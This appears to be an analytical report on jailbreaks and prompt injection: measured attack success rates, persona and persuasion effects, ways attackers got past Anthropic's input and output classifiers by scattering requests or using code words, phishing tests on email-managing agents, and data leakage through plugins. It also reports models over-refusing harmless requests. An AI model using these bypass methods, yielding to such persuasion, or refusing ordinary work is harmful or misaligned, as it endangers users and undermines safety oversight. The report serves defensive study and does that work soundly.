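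On the other hand, many of the questions were mild, because GPT-4's own safeguards kept it from writing very explicit ones. For the category "advocating for genocide", for example, it asked about population control. In many of the successful attacks, a character voiced hateful or false opinions, which is bad but much less dangerous than giving instructions for a weapon. Success rates across the three models also ranged from 96% for promoting xenophobia to 10% for spreading malware and zero for promoting cannibalism. Shah and colleagues got harmful answers to almost every question when a person adjusted the characters and kept the conversation going, which took 10 to 30 minutes per attack.

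### Current models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Nicola Franco heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which is independent of Anthropic. The study first appeared in June 2026, and Franco later added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved.

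| Attack family | What the attacker does | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Sends one reworded request, using appeals to authority, role-play or hypotheticals | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | Rewrites the request after each reply and keeps the most promising versions | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated refinement (partial runs) | Rewrites one request after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
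| Fixed templates | Applies ciphers, split text, DAN-style role-play and similar tricks | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Persona framing appears in the persuasion and template families, but Franco gives no success rate for role-play alone. The template figures combine six tricks, including DAN, each tried once on every request. Together they succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5, so DAN worked on at most about 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. The persuasion row gives the closest available figure for role-play that the attacker adapts to the request.

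Success rates have very probably fallen since 2023, but comparing these numbers with the 2023 ones is a poor way to estimate by how much, because the two studies used different requests, attackers and judges.

Franco counted an answer as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, called it harmful. The judges reviewed answers that a scoring model had flagged as likely successes during the attack. They disagreed a good deal, with Gemini 3.8 Flash confirming 20.0% of the flagged answers and GPT-6 Astra Pro 66.5%. For the persuasion and tree-search attacks together, the success rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one judge's vote is enough, 5.76% if four are required and 1.37% if all five are. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 under the loosest rules and better under the stricter ones, while Fable 5 does best under all of them.

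Franco also read a sample of answers to Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted, sometimes as a list of things "to recognise". A judge who read only the opening lines would have counted them as refusals.

Fable 5 did well partly because it often returned empty replies, which can't be harmful. It did so for 43.9% of the prompts in the two main families, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8 and 23.6% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 (9.74%) as against Opus 4.8 (10.13%). Even among these prompts, persuasion succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.69%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.07%) or Fable 5.1 (9.50%).

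Fable 5.1 did much worse than Fable 5 against a single persuasive message, but a newer attacker model wrote the messages for Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attack families about equally. I don't think that settles it, since a single message depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search can recover from a weak start. Franco has not rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker, and defends the direction of the change but not its size.

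Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that reviewers found the model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

Franco's tests left out the filters and monitoring that surround a finished product. Anthropic also describes a cybersecurity test with the safeguards on. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 ambiguous ones, which could serve good or bad ends. The attacker got useful information on two of the ambiguous queries and none of the harmful ones. This is consistent with Franco's results, in which Fable 5.1 gave way on only about 1% of cybersecurity requests. But it is weak evidence about fraud and other economic crime,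 where persuasion worked 15.7% of the time.

### Ordinary roles in the system prompt

Companies that build on a model often assign it a harmless role, such as English tutor or data analyst. Park and colleagues tested whether such a role changes how well the model resists a later jailbreak. Their attack used the model's word probabilities to adjust its wording. Against Llama-2-13B, an open-weight model from 2023, it succeeded on 14% of 50 harmful requests when the system prompt assigned no role. The researchers then ran the same attack with 15 role prompts that users had shared online. The success rate fell to 4% when the model was a performance engineer and rose to 64% when it was a philosophy tutor.

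A careful persona can make one model easier to attack and another slightly harder. Park and colleagues gave seven open-weight models personalities based on the five traits that psychologists commonly use, and attacked them in three ways. Under the same attack, a conscientious personality raised the success rate by 56 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, left it unchanged in Llama-2-13B and lowered it by 4 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The effects of job titles were just as unpredictable, and the performance engineer role that protected the 13B model raised the smaller model's rate from 2% to 20%.

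Traits had a fairly stable effect when the researchers fixed both the model and the attack. Across ten rewordings of each personality, the average order of risk stayed the same, with openness the riskiest and agreeableness the safest. But rewording raised the agreeable personality's rate from 6% to an average of 18.4%.

The sizes of these shifts deserve some caution. With 50 requests, each one is worth two points, so the 10-point fall comes from five requests. The 56-point jump in Llama-2-7B didn't recur on two other sets of requests, where attacks on that model never succeeded under any personality. All seven models are small and fairly old. Still, the results give developers a practical reason to test an assistant in the role it will have. Plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, never succeeded under any of the personalities, so a developer who tested only those would have missed these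 shifts.

### What happens over many tries

An attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them fail. Over 30 tries, Fable 5's 0.42% becomes about 12%, Opus 4.8's 3.00% becomes about 60% and Fable 5.1's 7.63% becomes about 91%.

Real tries are not independent, mainly because p is an average over very different requests. Suppose one request in ten works 76% of the time and the other nine never work. The average is 7.6%, but for a randomly chosen request, the chance that at least one of 30 tries succeeds is only about 10%, because repetition doesn't help with the other nine. Shah and colleagues found category rates from 0% to 100% within a single model, which suggests that real requests differ about this much.

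Franco's tree search provides a rough check on the formula. Its settings allow about two dozen prompts per request. If each prompt works as often as a persuasive message, the formula predicts a success rate of about 85% against Fable 5.1, but the measured rate was 8.75%. The two attacks differ, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain if the tries were close to independent. About half of the search's successes against Fable 5.1 also came in the first of its three rounds, as expected if the easy requests succeed early and the rest keep failing.

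Other kinds of dependence between attempts can raise or lower the chance of success. An attacker who reads a refusal and rewrites the request may do better on the next try, while a platform that notices a run of suspicious messages may block the account. If the model always picks its most likely next word, sending the same text again produces the same answer.

The formula does work for someone who tries each of 30 randomly chosen requests once and would accept any success. A company with millions of users is in a similar position. Ten thousand persuasive messages at a 0.42% success rate would produce about 42 harmful answers, whether or not the tries are independent.

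### Training and standing instructions

Companies train their models to refuse attacks that have already circulated. DAN had gone through 11 versions by the time of Shah's study, as users rewrote it and OpenAI patched against it. Franco credits safety training for the near-total failure of fixed templates today. That is plausible, but outside testers can't separate the effect of training from that of any filter on the company's servers.

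Training against one weakness doesn't reliably fix others. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree-search attacks on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, while persuasion attacks became far more effective overall. Training can also make a model refuse too much. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. Activation capping avoids retraining, but only whoever runs the model can use it.

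Writing a system prompt takes much less work than training a model. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 plain harmful requests in seven languages, without personas or other tricks. With no system prompt, 5.33% of the responses helped with the harm. On claude.ai, the company's consumer product, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, 0.47% did. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0% to 0.34%. For Sonnet 5, harmful responses fell from 3.33% to 0.80%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.59% to 1.54%.

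Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail, so the rates can't be compared with Franco's. They do matter to developers who use the model through the API, the interface for other companies' software, because their applications don't come with the claude.ai prompt.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks it if the content looks harmful. Since it isn't playing the character, it can catch a dangerous answer whatever persona the model has adopted. According to the security company NeuralTrust (2026), Anthropic's 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

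Those classifiers checked the user's input and the model's output separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around them by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model answer in code words that mean nothing without the question. The paper replaces them with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save computing power, the researchers then added a first check that needs less computation. In the final version, that check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

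Bosco and Srinivasan's simple activation-based detector missed every request wrapped in DAN. Anthropic's probe, which checks activations from all the model's layers and keeps checking while the model answers, missed about 1.4% of a stored collection of jailbreak attempts.

Anthropic paid testers to break each version. The table counts serious breaks, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

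| System | Serious breaks | Test queries | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The number of breaks per 1,000 queries counts discoveries of a method that works across many questions, and most of the queries were steps towards finding one, so it is not an attack success rate. But NeuralTrust puts 4.4% and "0.005 per 1,000 queries" in the same row of a table, which makes the newer system look thousands of times better. On Anthropic's own measure it is about 3.7 times better than the older design, and even that is uncertain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up three or four serious breaks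 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Nobody in the paid programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Expert testers outside the programme found such methods for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in December 2025, or one query in 2,000, and some of those flags were presumably correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. The fairer comparison is with their own rebuilt version of the older design, which refused only 0.073%. The final system improves more on computation, adding only 3.5% as much as the older design did.

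Classifiers can also make an attack less useful when it gets through. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, using two methods of disguising the requests and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. A success rate based only on whether the model answered would not reflect this loss of accuracy.

The main limitation of these classifiers is that they cover only weapons of mass destruction, so they don't stop a persona from producing racist abuse or explaining tax fraud. Anthropic has separate classifiers for cybersecurity. It chose a wide safety margin for the ones on Fable 5.1 and accepts that they will block some harmless work.

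### Monitoring accounts

Some attacks contain no single message that a classifier ought to block. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws. In 10 of its 11 reported breaks, the testers had split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, and in all four a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Requests that stated the real goal triggered the safeguards.

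Someone who reviews an account across many conversations has a better chance of noticing this, and could also stop a user on the thirtieth try. Anthropic lists offline monitoring and investigation among its production safeguards, but does not report how much they reduce successful attacks. Franco sent tens of thousands of attack prompts to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 through a hosted gateway, and the only interruptions the study mentions are a software bug and running out of credit.

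## How deceiving a model resembles deceiving a person, and where it differs

Some of the persuasive messages in Franco's tests appealed to authority, as con artists do. If assistants fail for the same reasons as gullible employees, companies can protect them with the precautions they already take for their staff; otherwise, some of those precautions won't help.

### Deceiving a person

Social engineering usually starts with a pretext, a false but plausible reason for the request, and the attacker often impersonates someone the victim trusts. In a common type of phishing email, the sender poses as the victim's bank, claims to have suspended the account because of a security problem, and offers a link to restore it. The link leads to a fake login page that records the password.

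The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted the ways of getting people to agree into six principles, which security researchers have borrowed to describe scams:

- **Authority:** people defer to experts and superiors, so a phisher writes as the bank or the boss.
- **Social proof:** people copy what others do. A fake system administrator asks the victim to test a link and adds that colleagues are already testing it.
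- **Liking:** people help those they know or resemble, so the message seems to come from a friend.
- **Commitment:** people try to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to, so a small request comes before the large one.
- **Reciprocity:** people return favours, so the attacker first offers something useful.
- **Scarcity:** people hurry when time or supplies are short, so the account will close tonight.

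Cialdini later added a seventh, unity, which is the pull of a shared identity such as family or nationality.

Scammers don't use these principles equally. In *Persuasion and Phishing*, Khadka (2024) analysed 200 phishing emails from 2014 to 2023, using a list that merges Cialdini's principles with two other sets. Authority appeared in 116 of the emails, scarcity in 68 and social proof in only 7. Reciprocity appeared in 129, but this figure deserves little weight because Khadka counted even words like "update" as a sign that the sender was offering something. The emails came from a public archive of reported scams, so the counts show what scammers write, not which emails work.

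*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (Montañez, Golob and Xu, 2020) reports that a heavy workload, stress and lack of experience make people easier to deceive. A stressed reader may focus on an email's alarming text and overlook the odd sender address. People are also more likely to fall for an attack when attacks are rare. Being aware of the danger doesn't reliably protect them, because most of these attacks aim to trigger automatic responses.

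### Claiming a role and assigning one

An attacker can use a false identity against a model in two ways. He can claim a role himself, for instance by writing that he is the system's administrator, or he can give the model a role, as in a persona attack. Claiming a role is ordinary impersonation. The model can behave as helpfully as usual and still do harm, because it acts on a false statement about who is asking.

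Assigning a role has no good human equivalent. An actor who plays a poisoner doesn't hand out real recipes for poison, because he keeps his own judgement about what he is doing. A model's refusals weaken when it plays a part, even though nobody has told it anything false. Checking identity can expose a sender who falsely claims to be the administrator, but it doesn't help against an assigned role, which involves no claim to check.

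PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, divides prompt injection into six classes. It puts claimed roles under "social engineering" and assigned roles under "scenario framing". Damianakis and Psounis started from the decisions a model has to make about an instruction, such as where the text came from and whether there is a good reason to comply. Each class covers the attacks that distort one of these decisions while the request itself stays the same. They present the number six as a working hypothesis, though none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class.

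These attack types differ in what the attacker changes. Claiming in plain prose to be the administrator is social engineering, but formatting the same claim to look like a system message is structural spoofing. Giving a false real-world purpose for a request is also social engineering, while setting the request in a fictional world is scenario framing.

One attack can fall into several classes. The "grandma" exploit both gives the model a role and makes an emotional appeal, though Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) classify it as an emotional appeal in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. Among the benchmark attacks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, about three-quarters of those that used scenario framing also used social engineering.

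### What attackers write

Damianakis and Psounis counted how often each class appears in three sets of attacks. The first contains 4,663 templates from thirteen public benchmarks. The second is a sample of 4,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attempts against its defences. The third consists of thirteen incidents that became public between 2024 and 2026.

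| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Attacks on a live defence | Incidents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, by imitating a trusted format | 35% | 76% | 5 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% | 1 |
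| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% | 2 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or the model's role | 14% | 4% | 2 |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% | 2 |

The percentages in each column add up to more than 100 because most attacks combine classes. A Claude model assigned the labels. They closely matched the labels the first author gave to 300 of the records without seeing the model's. No second person checked them.

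The 67% describes what attackers tried, not what worked. Across LLMail-Inject and one other competition, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal.

The benchmark figures depend heavily on which benchmarks the researchers included. BrowseSafe, which tests browser assistants, supplied 1,079 of the 4,663 templates. Social engineering appears in 82% of its templates and scenario framing in 51%, so BrowseSafe accounts for well over four-fifths of the scenario framing in the benchmark column. The largest benchmark, with 2,000 templates, has no examples of either class. The apparent fall in scenario framing from 14% to 4% is therefore weak evidence of how attackers adapt.

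In the competition, people who faced a working defence often gave the assistant a false reason to comply and seldom gave it a new character. This is probably because the attacker of an email assistant doesn't need to give it a character without scruples, though Damianakis and Psounis did not test this explanation. Safety training doesn't forbid sending an email, so the attacker only has to make the assistant believe that someone with the right to ask wants the email sent.

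OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reported that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. Two incidents out of thirteen seem like weak support for this, but several things could explain the discrepancy.

OpenAI was describing the most effective attacks, while PIAtlas counts attacks without weighing how well they work. A list of thirteen incidents is also very short. Even if they were a random sample, two in thirteen would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 45%. The sample is not random, because it leans towards systems connected to tools. Some of the incidents are also two years old, while OpenAI describes a recent trend.

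Definitions of social engineering differ too. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an email with instructions worded as routine steps for the human recipient. Damianakis and Psounis classify that wording as instruction manipulation, and count only the compliance reason the email gave for not mentioning it as social engineering. OpenAI would probably count the whole email, because the attacker disguised an instruction as ordinary office work. By that broader definition, more of the thirteen incidents might qualify.

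OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders can't check its statement. The competition's results are at least consistent with it, since two-thirds of the attacks used social engineering. But even more of them imitated a trusted format, which only loosely resembles deceiving a person, because a clerk who receives a forged letter from the director still knows that he is reading a letter.

### Testing persuasion on models

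Researchers have tested whether persuasion works on a model, which counts of attacks can't show, by adding persuasion to requests that models tend to refuse.

In January 2024, Zeng and colleagues made an early attempt to persuade models to answer harmful requests. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, ranging from logical appeals and expert endorsement to threats and false promises, and trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with them. They counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it the highest of five harmfulness scores. Within ten trials, more than 92% of the requests succeeded against Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the trials were independent, a success rate of about 22% per trial would be enough to reach that figure.

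A request rewritten to be persuasive may also sound milder or more academic, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of persuasion. The experiment is also old, and the companies have retrained their models many times since.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, ran a cleaner test in *Call Me A Jerk* (2025). They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each of the seven principles, they wrote a message that used it and a control message of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran each version 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in total, and had a language model judge whether GPT-4o mini complied. GPT-4o mini complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used a principle.

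Meincke and colleagues now call this a preliminary study. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues published the follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, in PNAS in May 2026. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason step by step before answering. They asked the models how to make six regulated substances, each from a different pharmacological group. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and message type, or 126,000 in total. Compliance, which this time included partial answers, rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

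The table gives the compliance rate without and then with each principle.

| Principle | 2025: insult | 2025: lidocaine | 2026: six substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100.0% | 0.7% → 100.0% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
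| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

In the control conditions, GPT-4o mini answered the same lidocaine question between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the supposedly neutral words around it. Small differences in wording can therefore matter as much as persuasion, and the table can't show which principle is strongest. Meincke and colleagues say the same in both studies. There is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect. Compliance rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons in 2025, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if each were a coin toss, and in all 21 combinations of model and principle in 2026.

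Commitment had the largest effect in the 2026 study and accounted for about a third of the total increase. In those conversations, the model had already answered an easier question of the same kind. People who have done this may feel that they should be consistent. The model's behavior has a simpler explanation, since one chemistry answer in a transcript is most likely to be followed by another. The human principle predicts the result correctly, but a desire for consistency need not be the cause.

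Meincke and colleagues think that models learn such responses from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human ratings then rewards politeness and cooperation. Two of the researchers told the psychology news site PsyPost something that fits this explanation: a model is more likely to comply if the user mentions a survey of people who favour doing so, but a survey of AIs has no effect (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*).

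The 16-point increase in the 2026 study shows what a careful persuader can achieve with selected requests, not how often persuasion works on any given request. The researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained, since persuasion can't make a visible difference at either extreme. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models often notice an obvious tactic and then refuse more firmly. To create time pressure, the researchers had to bury a scheduled reboot in a long list of dull technical details.

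All three models were also the smaller, cheaper versions their makers offer. Franco's much lower rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggest that larger models resist better, though the requests and judging were different.

Many of the 2026 prompts also placed the model in a story, telling it that it was a student and having another character make the request. In PIAtlas's terms, they mixed scenario framing with social engineering. The control prompts used the same story, so the increase does come from the change of character or relationship. But the model was favouring a fictional expert or relative, which may not be quite the same as believing a real user's claim to be one.

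### Phishing an assistant that reads email

According to *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), earlier benchmarks mainly measure whether an agent carries out harmful instructions or resists injected ones, not whether someone can manipulate it through ordinary conversation.

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models in a way that more closely resembled phishing a person. They gave models the job of managing an inbox and sent them emails that relied only on persuasion. The emails could not include fake system messages or commands to ignore previous instructions. For each email, the model chose an action, such as reporting it, replying or providing information, and drafted a reply if one seemed necessary.

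Six models safely handled every phishing email taken from public collections. Tan and colleagues then used each model's reactions to adapt new emails to it. On a susceptibility scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 against unadapted synthetic emails and 0.95 against the adapted ones. Kimi-K2.5 also did badly. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 often failed to treat the adapted emails as phishing but complied with them less. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little. In an evaluation of nine agents, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

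The perfect scores on the older emails probably make the models look better than they are, because some of those collections date from 2005 to 2008 and the models may have seen the emails, or many like them, during training. The failure rates, however, may overstate the danger. Tan and colleagues counted an email as detected only if the model reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from it, so a model that replied with a cautious question was counted as failing to detect it. The compliance rate measures harm better, but it too records only the actions the models chose and the drafts they wrote, since they didn't send anything.

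An assistant that manages someone's mail is supposed to act on reasonable requests from colleagues. The result matters because the requests in these emails seemed like reasonable, normal business.

### Is the assistant like a customer service agent?

Because injections resemble social engineering, OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person would have in the assistant's position and then build those. It compares the assistant to a human customer service agent who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer trusts the agent to pay out for good reasons, but customers may lie about a missing refund or threaten him. The company gives him rules but expects that someone will deceive him anyway, so its computer systems limit how much he can refund to any one customer and flag likely phishing emails.

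One argument for this approach is that filters aren't enough on their own. According to OpenAI, classifiers that screen incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. For the same reason, OpenAI checks the links that ChatGPT opens, which limits the damage after an attacker has deceived the model.

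The AI news site The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* criticises an earlier, looser version of the comparison. In December 2025, OpenAI had likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder calls this misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, language models' inability to reliably distinguish a user's instructions from malicious ones. People can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models. In The Decoder's view, the comparison therefore shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for assistants to fall for scams because people do.

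The complaint about responsibility is weaker against the customer service version, which The Decoder had not yet seen. Capping refunds is the employer's job, and for an assistant, the companies that build and run it take the employer's role. Users still bear some of the responsibility, because OpenAI also tells them to check confirmation requests carefully.

The technical complaint is right about many attacks. Suppose Ines's assistant opens a web page to check a date and follows a command hidden there. A model that reliably separated instructions from data would ignore the command, and a human assistant would rarely make that mistake. But even perfect separation wouldn't help if a stranger posing as a director emailed Ines to ask for the salary figures, and she had told the assistant to deal with whatever is simple. Because she has authorised it to act on her mail, the assistant has to work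 out whether the sender is genuine and whether she would want the figures sent. A human assistant faces the same problem, and Tan's experiment tests something close to it.

Meincke and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from The Decoder, calling the vulnerability in their experiments "sociological, not technical". They studied users who persuade a model directly. There the model doesn't mistake data for instructions, because the user is entitled to give instructions and only the request is objectionable. Each side seems to be right about the attacks it considered.

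The comparison can also be tested on particular points.

| | A human employee | An AI assistant | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | Grows suspicious when the same caller keeps trying | Doesn't notice repeated attempts in separate conversations, though the platform may | Poorly |
| Identical copies | Colleagues differ, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next | One model serves many users, so a successful trick can work on all of them | Poorly |
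| Memory of past attempts | Remembers a suspicious call and warns others | Retains nothing unless the platform stores it and puts it back into the context window | Poorly |
| Checking by another route | Can phone the director on a known number | Can use only the tools it has, and the results enter the same context window as the attacker's text | Partly |
| Training | Helps, but awareness alone doesn't reliably protect | One update reaches every copy, but adapted attacks can still work | Partly |
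| Limits on powers | A refund cap works even when a lie succeeds | A cap outside the model works in the same way | Well |

The Decoder's point about training is weaker than it seems. People can learn about scams, but Montañez and colleagues found that awareness alone often fails to protect them. A company can train a model on far more attacks than any employee will ever see. According to The Decoder, OpenAI does this by training its assistant against an automated attacker that learns from its own failures. A model also doesn't get tired towards the end of a long inbox as people do. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human agent, though using such a model won't always be feasible or affordable. So far, Tan's results show that models differ widely and that the field as a whole is not immune.

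The most serious difference is that an assistant's users all rely on identical copies of the same model. A phisher who fools one clerk has to start again with the next. An attacker who finds an email that works on a popular assistant can send it to everyone who uses that assistant, and he can practise beforehand on his own account, where no victim will notice the failures. The email won't work every time, but with so many targets he needs only some attempts to succeed. The same uniformity helps the defender once someone reports the attack, because the company can change the model or the platform for all users at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of clerks.

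The comparison with deceiving a person suggests a defence that developers could still build, which is to check a claim by another route. Damianakis and Psounis list verifying authority outside the prompt as a countermeasure to social engineering. If an email supposedly comes from the theatre's director, ordinary software can compare the sender's address with a stored one and stop the reply if they don't match. Neither the attacker nor the assistant can change the result through persuasion. Asking the model whether the email looks genuine is much weaker, because the model bases its answer partly on text that the attacker wrote.

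Limits on what an assistant can do carry over best from people to models, and they work regardless of why the assistant failed. A cap on refunds prevents a large loss whether the model believed a lie or obeyed a hidden command. Refunds are easy to limit because a company can decide in advance how much money it is willing to lose to each dishonest customer, and it can sometimes get the money back. The harm from a leak of Ines's mailbox can't be capped this way, because a single message can contain the letter from her doctor, and nobody can recall it once it has been sent.

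## How data travels through a plugin and where it can escape

Data from Ines's mailbox can leak even if nobody deceives her assistant. Whenever a plugin runs, it sends something she typed or stored to another company's computer. How much it sends depends on the plugin's maker, the platform and the model, and Ines sees very little of it.

### One call, from question to answer

Iqbal and colleagues published simplified versions of the two files behind Kayak's 2023 ChatGPT plugin. One, the manifest, gives the plugin's name, a description for people, another for the model, the login type, a contact address and a link to the legal terms. The other lists the requests Kayak's server accepts and the details that go with each. Suppose Ines turned this plugin on in 2023 and had a long chat with ChatGPT about a visiting director, including his contract and his bad back. She then asked for a flight to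 Lisbon the following Friday, without saying where it should start.

By this point, the platform has put the plugin's description for the model and the list of requests into the context window. Kayak's description is a single line. No data about Ines has left the platform yet, unless the plugin makes her log in. Iqbal and colleagues point out that a plugin can require an account it doesn't need, for instance to show the news, and then link everything she later asks to her email address.

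The model now decides whether the question calls for a plugin, and which one. A poor choice sends the question to the wrong company. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use its plugin for any travel question. When the researchers installed it with two other travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. The shop Tira sold only beauty products but mentioned this only in the description written for people, so ChatGPT also sent it questions about groceries. This kind of mistake could matter more if the questions were about medicines.

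Next the model fills in the parameters, which are the blanks in the request. One of Kayak's is the flight's origin, which the search approximates if the user doesn't give one. The director's bad back is unlikely to fit in a blank for a city, but could easily end up in one that asks for the user's whole question. Even without such a blank, the model may pass on more than the task needs. Iqbal and colleagues gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, and asked it to arrange a trip through a plugin called Magic. ChatGPT included all these details in the request. Magic's description had told the model that it did not need to ask for names or email addresses, but the model already had them from the conversation.

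Some plugins need a lot of text to work. PDF Exporter turned conversations into documents, so its server received the conversation, which in the researchers' test included login details. According to its privacy policy, the plugin collected no personal information, but the researchers found nothing in its files that would remove such information.

The platform then sends the request. OpenAI required an encrypted connection, so the main risk is at the destination. The platform could add details that Ines never typed, such as her country and state, which would help to guess the missing airport. It also gave plugins an identifier for each user that expired within a day, or sooner if the chat session ended. This makes it harder for a plugin's maker to recognise her next week, unless she logs in.

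If the plugin needs a login, the request also carries a token, a string of characters that a server accepts in place of a password. The safer arrangement is a standard called OAuth. Ines logs in with the service itself, which issues a token with limited rights, so the plugin's maker never sees her password. Other plugins didn't use OAuth. ChatSSHPlug, which managed users' servers, asked directly for the password or private key. This is credential exposure, in which a password, key or token ends up where someone other than its owner can read it. Even if the plugin's maker is honest, the credentials can be stolen in a break-in.

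The plugin's server handles the request and sends back an answer, and the platform has no control over what the server keeps. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) warn in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* that deleting a chat in ChatGPT may not delete the copy on a plugin maker's server. The server may also have broken access control, meaning that it fails to check whether people requesting data have a right to it. An outsider can then get the data from the server without going through the assistant.

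Finally, the answer enters the context window, and the model rewrites it for Ines. The answer stays there for the rest of the conversation, and the model can use it to fill in the blanks of other plugins. This is often what the user wants. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) gives the example of someone who finds a flight with one app and then uses another to add the departure to a calendar. The calendar app doesn't read the conversation itself but gets whatever the model passes on.

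Wu and colleagues found that the model in a custom GPT for healthy recipes passed too much data to one of its two actions (actions are the successors of plugins). The action that looked up recipes received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, but the one that served advertisements received the entire question, including health information.

With Ines's mailbox, the data mainly flows the other way, from the plugin to the model. Her mail provider already has her mail, so it learns little from the request. The new risk is that the response puts her emails into the context window, and the model can then copy them into a request to another company. An attacker can cause this by planting instructions in an email, but a poorly defined input field in a legitimate plugin can cause it too.

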